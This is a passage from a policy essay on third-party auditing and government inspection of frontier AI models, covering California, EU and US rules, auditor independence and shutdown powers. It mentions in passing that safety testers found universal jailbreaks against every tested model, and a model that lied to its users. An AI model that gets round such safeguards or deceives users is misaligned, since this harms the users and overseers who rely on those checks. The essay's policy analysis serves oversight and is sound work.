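TRUSTe's seals also support a broader objection, that certificates reassure the public without finding problems. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2011), the economist Benjamin Edelman found that websites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as websites without it. Dubious sites had more to gain from a seal than honest sites with loyal customers, and the requirements were lax enough to let them in. Frontier AI developers are too well known for quite the same thing to happen, but a developer with a bad safety record would also have the most to gain from a certificate that was easy to get. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* that badly designed outside assessment could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

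Making the check compulsory doesn't necessarily help. Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law requiring employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish the results of a yearly bias audit. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found 18 audits. Employers have a lot of discretion to decide that the law doesn't apply to them, so outsiders couldn't tell how many of the rest were breaking it. PIP's certificate was also compulsory, and TÜV did roughly what the rules specified.

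On the other hand, a company can withdraw from a voluntary check when it becomes inconvenient. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes how its members, the leading developers, use outside assessments "where appropriate", and the members decide when that is. The White House Accord's pledge to work with an outside auditor is also voluntary, as NPR noted. Anthropic gave six METR employees laptops and passes without being legally required to. This is more access than most legislators would have thought to require, but no law appears to stop Anthropic from withdrawing it after a harsh report.

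Compulsory inspections can work when the inspectors have real powers. California's workplace safety regulator chooses some employers at random for inspection and can fine them for violations. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) found 9.4% fewer injuries at inspected workplaces than at similar ones that had been eligible but weren't chosen. Those inspectors looked at the machines and the people using them, whereas TÜV looked mostly at PIP's paperwork. The difference suggests that minimal compliance results mainly from what a law requires. If a law requires only a certificate, companies will look for the cheapest one, but a law that lets an inspector choose which models and records to examine would be harder to satisfy.

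## What does the law require, and what can governments inspect themselves?

As of late November 2026, no American or European law in force requires the developer of a frontier model to hire an outside inspector. Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028. California has created a voluntary scheme that it may make compulsory. Since August, the European Commission has been able to demand access to a model and test it.

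### State laws on disclosure and audits

California's SB 53 relies mainly on what developers disclose. A large frontier developer must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and release a report with each new model. The report must state how far outside evaluators took part in assessing the risks, but a developer can lawfully report that none did. An earlier version of the bill required independent audits from 2030. Legislators dropped that requirement to satisfy opponents, according to the California State Assembly analysis.

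Developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment they make of the catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries are useful because much of the trouble in 2026 started before release. But the developer's own staff write the assessments, and the California Legislature exempted the reports from public records requests, so outside experts can't check them.

SB 53 also gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat. OpenAI took longer than 15 days to warn Australia about the Medicare break-in, but the deadline probably didn't apply. The law mostly covers incidents that kill or injure someone or that show a greater risk of catastrophe.

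New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. Large developers will have to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours, but they won't have to give outside inspectors access.

Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring an independent audit every year from 2028. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so it covers OpenAI and Anthropic but not a small company that builds a dangerous model. A yearly audit is better suited to checking how a company makes decisions than to checking its models, which change far more often.

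### California's verification organisations

The idea of licensing private inspectors for AI predates the current laws. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed that governments set the results they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Fathom published its own version in June 2025 and called the inspectors independent verification organisations (IVOs). One advantage of this approach is that specialists can update a test much faster than a legislature can amend a law. But if developers choose among several licensed inspectors, they may look for the most lenient, as bond sellers did with the rating agencies.

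California adopted part of this model in SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. An expert panel convened by Newsom had favoured outside assessment in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). Sen. Jerry McNerney's office says the law puts that advice into practice (*Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). The law takes effect in January 2027, but the state's Government Operations Agency has until January 2028 to decide how organisations qualify.

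Developers don't have to hire an IVO. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), also gives IVOs no right of access to models, records or employees. They will have to negotiate for access, as METR and Apollo do now.

When designating IVOs, the agency must consider whether they have the technical expertise, manage their conflicts of interest and are free from the developer's control. An IVO may take payment at market rates from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. But the developer would still choose its inspector, as Gujarat's factories did before the experiment there, and could pick a friendlier one the following year. When the bill passed, The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) noted that METR had received free credits from OpenAI, and SB 813 doesn't settle whether such credits count as payment.

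The agency also has to write procedures for suspending an IVO, and must consider conflicts of interest, false statements, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity. If METR became an IVO, it might have to answer for an incident like the stolen access key. Each IVO will report yearly to the agency and the legislature on its own methods, funding and governance, not on what it found at developers. It may redact the report, but must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

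#### Does verification protect a company in court?

An early version of SB 813 would have required courts to presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care if someone sued over an injury or property damage the model caused. The person suing would have had to prove otherwise. Legislators removed this presumption before they passed the bill. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) includes the earlier versions.

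Under the final law, a company's audit to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," such a case. A developer can therefore show the jury that it had an audit, but the person suing doesn't start at a disadvantage. The law also creates no liability merely for failing to meet one of its standards.

Legislators were probably right to remove the presumption while nobody knows how good these audits will be. The presumption would have given developers a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier, and people harmed by a certified model could have faced the same trouble as the women who sued TÜV. But it was also the best reason for a company to volunteer. Without it, the scheme depends on customers or insurers asking for verification.

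#### The register of auditors

Newsom signed AB 1405 on the same day. It requires the state to open a public register of AI auditors by January 2029, after which only registered auditors may sell or carry out a "covered" audit. SB 813 defines a covered audit as an audit of the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law. A test of whether a model can hack into a bank probably doesn't count, so METR and Apollo may be able to do most of their current work without registering.

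Under the independence rules set out in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a registered auditor can't take on a covered audit if she has a relationship with the company that would reasonably be expected to impair her objectivity. She also can't seek or negotiate for a job there while taking part in the audit. The job-seeking rule would have forbidden the job talks that METR disclosed in its November assessment of Anthropic, had that been a covered audit. An earlier version of the bill also barred auditors from inspecting a company within 12 months of working there, and from taking a job there within 12 months of the audit. Legislators removed both limits, so an auditor can apply for a job at the company as soon as she finishes the audit.

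Members of the public will be able to report misconduct by auditors. The agency can then investigate, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. The agency expected to spend $5 million to $10 million a year running the 2025 version of the scheme, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025).

CNBC reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the two bills. The endorsements placed little burden on them, since neither law requires them to hire anyone. But Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, also wrote that the company would prefer mandatory technical assessments at the federal level, which would be a greater burden.

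### What Newsom's experts recommended

In September, Newsom appointed four outside experts, including Hadfield, to advise on stronger rules. The agency published the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, in November. The report recommends making outside verification compulsory. The state would set minimum standards, and companies would undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

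Licensed IVOs would turn those standards into tests. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that they would have "sufficient" access to models and give state regulators unredacted findings. A developer could still keep some evidence from the public, but a single evaluator would no longer be the only outsider to see it. This would have helped with METR's November assessment of Anthropic, because a state expert could also have examined the ambiguous evidence.

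The state would also consider assigning auditors to companies instead of letting companies hire them. This resembles the random assignment in Gujarat, and would do more for auditors' independence than anything in the two laws Newsom signed. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. CalMatters lists several further recommendations:

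- Developers would report critical safety incidents within 48 hours, and the state would expand incident reporting.
- They would disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, and the state could limit that use.
- They would have to show that they can shut down their models in an emergency.
- A surcharge on auditors' fees would help pay for CalCompute, a public computing service.

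Under the report's proposal, officials could also order a shutdown themselves if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. The order would take effect at once, though the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift it when the danger had passed. An inspector's finding could then stop a model without the company's consent, but only in extreme cases, and probably not if the model had only lied to its users.

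Jefferson Public Radio reported in October that the experts would consider whether companies should have to host embedded evaluators. Newsom's summary of the report calls for "ongoing" outside oversight but doesn't mention placing inspectors inside companies. The omission may not matter much if an IVO working from its own office can examine checkpoints and speak freely to the developer's staff. But the legislature would have to define "sufficient" access, or each developer would argue for its own definition.

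The recommendations are not binding. Legislators can introduce new bills from 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers. He didn't mention compulsory audits in the part of his statement that CalMatters quotes.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act treats high-risk uses of AI separately from general-purpose models such as Claude or GPT. Most companies that sell a high-risk system, such as software for choosing job applicants, can assess it themselves. A company that sells certain biometric systems can assess them itself only if it has followed approved standards. Otherwise, it has to hire a notified body, an outside certifier designated by a national authority. AI inside a medical device or a lift follows the existing rules for that product, which often require a notified body too.

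In the EU, a notified body must have no stake in the company it assesses. It can examine the technical documents and training data, and the trained model if other checks aren't enough. If it refuses a certificate, the company can't sell the system there. These rules are stronger than anything in California's current laws, but they apply to few systems, and the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems until at least December 2027.

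For general-purpose models, the Act recommends outside evaluators but doesn't require them, as NPR noted. The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, goes further. Developers who sign it promise to have independent external evaluators test their most powerful models for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. There are two exceptions:

- The developer can show that the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already passed a full assessment.
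- The developer can't find a qualified evaluator despite searching early, for example with a public call that stays open for 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The exception for failed searches could excuse many developers because qualified evaluators are scarce. The code is also voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, so it has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Developers send their evaluators' reports to the Commission's AI Office, but the public may get only a summary.

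Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. If a company's answers are not enough to judge whether it complies, the Commission can carry out its own evaluation of the model. It can also do this to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. It can demand access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, including source code, and it can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation.

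If the Commission finds a serious risk, it can order the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, for offences that include refusing access. A company with $50 billion in yearly revenue could be fined up to $1.5 billion for refusing.

The Commission has more formal power than any other inspector in this field. But the Act mainly covers models that companies put on the European market and largely exempts research before release, so it is doubtful that the Commission could have insisted on testing the unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

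### Congress and the White House

*Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that would bring in audits and transparency reports for frontier developers. Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, took it from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act, and introduced it in July 2026. The government would license IVOs to check companies against safety criteria. Fathom helped draft the bill. Lehane said he had told one of its sponsors that OpenAI supported the IVO provision.

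A federal law would cover developers nationwide and spare them from satisfying a different inspector in each state. But Representative Ted Lieu was still calling for a committee vote in September, and there is no sign that it has happened. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The White House has tried to discourage state laws, including through an executive order in December 2025 (Hatheway, 2026, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*). An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, so California and Illinois can continue with theirs.

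The signatories of the one-page White House Accord of 29 September agree that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely, and that they will work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The Accord doesn't define independence, guarantee access or require a published report. Trump called it "morally binding", which in practice means that nobody can sue a company for breaking it. A company could probably comply by hiring a consultancy to read its safety policy for a week. If it then advertised this as a thorough independent audit, it might face a deception case over the advertisement, like the one against TRUSTe.

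The table compares what an outside inspector can expect under the rules in California, Europe and the White House Accord.

| Rules | Is outside inspection compulsory? | Who counts as independent? | Guaranteed access | Who sees the report? | What follows from a bad one? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No | Not defined | None | The developer, which publishes a summary | Nothing automatic |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | An auditor free of the developer's control, whose fee doesn't depend on the result | None | The developer | Nothing automatic |
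| California's November proposals | Yes | An organisation licensed by the state | "Sufficient" access to models | State regulators, in full | The state could order a shutdown in an extreme case |
| EU rules for high-risk systems | Only for some systems | A notified body with no stake in the company | Documents, training data and, if necessary, the model | The company, and authorities on request | The company can't sell the system |
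| EU Code of Practice | For signatories, with two exceptions | A qualified external evaluator | Enough for the evaluation, without exact terms | The AI Office | The developer must consider it when judging the risk |
| Evaluation by the Commission | Yes, if the Commission decides on one | The Commission's staff or experts it appoints | The model and its source code | The Commission | Restrictions, withdrawal or a fine |
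| White House Accord | No | Not defined | None | Left to the company | Nothing |

### What the British and American institutes may inspect

Neither the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) nor its American counterpart has a legal right to examine a model. Each inspects what a developer agrees to show it, so its access varies by model. For instance, AISI has tested models before release and with their misuse filters switched off, but its researchers couldn't read GPT-5's chain of thought.

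Developers get free expert testing in return. In its December 2025 report, AISI said it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. But the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak (a trick that defeats a model's safety rules across many kinds of request) had risen from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. Developers can still legally leave AISI out of testing, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1.

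The American body, until recently called CAISI, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Hatheway writes that it also works through voluntary agreements and concentrates on risks to national security. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) describes how officials hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned a few months later, and the centre has had no permanent head since. It has also stopped publishing its assessments of AI systems, and by August members of Congress were asking why.

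The US government can influence a model's release even when no law gives inspectors any powers. In June 2026, Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, an essay by a former White House official who says he isn't speaking for OpenAI, argued that a supposedly voluntary federal testing programme had become a licensing system. The government had revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable model over security fears, and OpenAI had limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of American companies, apparently at the government's request. The essay said that nobody, including the officials, knew what a developer had to do to get approval. By September, Trump was promoting self-policing instead. A company can't prepare for an inspection if neither the standard nor the inspector's powers are settled, and the public can't tell whether a model was held back for a good reason.

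### Should the state do the inspecting?

A legislature could give state inspectors powers that private ones can't easily match, such as entering a developer's offices, demanding records and ordering changes, as bank examiners do. At present, only the Commission has anything close to these powers. But private inspectors don't need all of them. Under California's November proposals, IVOs would do the testing and the state would decide what to do about the results.

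Expertise is harder to secure by law. CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth as much as AISI, which implies a British budget of around $80 million. In six months, METR's donors committed about seven times CAISSI's yearly budget. Hatheway notes that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs in the United States go straight into industry, drawn by pay that universities can't match. Governments and private evaluators also struggle to match it, though private evaluators aren't bound by civil service pay scales. State inspectors have an advantage in a few subjects, such as nuclear weapons, where the relevant knowledge is secret.

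Politicians can also put pressure on state inspectors. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the industry, while others think a closer relationship might bring the centre more money. Nobody has shown that the White House changed a finding, but outsiders couldn't easily detect a change because CAISSI no longer publishes its assessments. AISI also depends on ministers for its budget.

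Private evaluators face pressure from the companies rather than from politicians. The state can reduce company pressure, by assigning the evaluators and paying them from a common fund, more easily than a private body can reduce political pressure. A private evaluator with the right to publish can also criticise the government, whereas a government inspector may need permission. Licensed private inspectors therefore seem the better choice for routine testing, provided that developers don't pick them.

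The state would still need its own technical staff. Otherwise, officials would have to accept an IVO's report on trust, or take the developer's side when the two disagreed, as some Federal Aviation Administration managers did with Boeing. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asked the Associated Press what role government testing has if companies hire their own evaluators. One answer is that government testers could repeat a random share of the private inspectors' tests, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. They would need the same models and access as the private inspectors, which neither AISI nor CAISI can now demand.
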